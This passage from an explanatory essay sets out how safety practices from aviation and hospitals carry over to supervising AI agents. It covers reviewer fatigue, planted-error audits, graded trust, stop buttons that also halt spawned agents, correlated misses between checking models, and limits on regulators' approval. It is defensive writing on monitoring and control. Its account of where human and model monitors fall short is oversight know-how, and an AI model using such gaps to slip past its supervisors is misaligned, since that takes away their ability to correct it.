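The lessons that transfer directly are mostly about the human supervisors. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions gets tired and comes to trust a system that usually works, just as someone watching a gauge does. Organisations that use AI can therefore limit reviewers' workloads, measure how many planted errors they catch, and give them authority that matches their responsibility. The practices of reporting near misses and keeping safeguards independent of one another also transfer.

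Lessons about machines usually need changes:

- **Graded trust.** A hospital gives a resident more independence one task at a time, and a company can do the same with an agent. But a new version of the model is in some ways a new trainee, and a decision to trust it may apply to thousands of copies at once.
- **Stop buttons.** Stopping an agent must also stop any other agents it has started and cancel the actions it has scheduled. It should leave a record of what remains half done, so that a person can finish or reverse the work.
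- **Second checks.** A second model can be useful, but the company must measure how often both models miss the same fault.
- **Failure rates.** A figure from testing should allow for repeated attempts, and it needs checking again when the model or its tools change.

A few assumptions from older fields do not hold for AI. Aviation could rely for a time on pilots who had learned to fly before the automation arrived, but some supervisors of AI will never have done the work themselves. Supervisors also generally cannot read everything a system produces once it writes faster than people can read. A regulator cannot approve a general-purpose agent once for all its uses, as it approves a type of aircraft. It could still approve a particular version for a particular task, with fixed tools and access, but that system would be much narrower than the one most users want.
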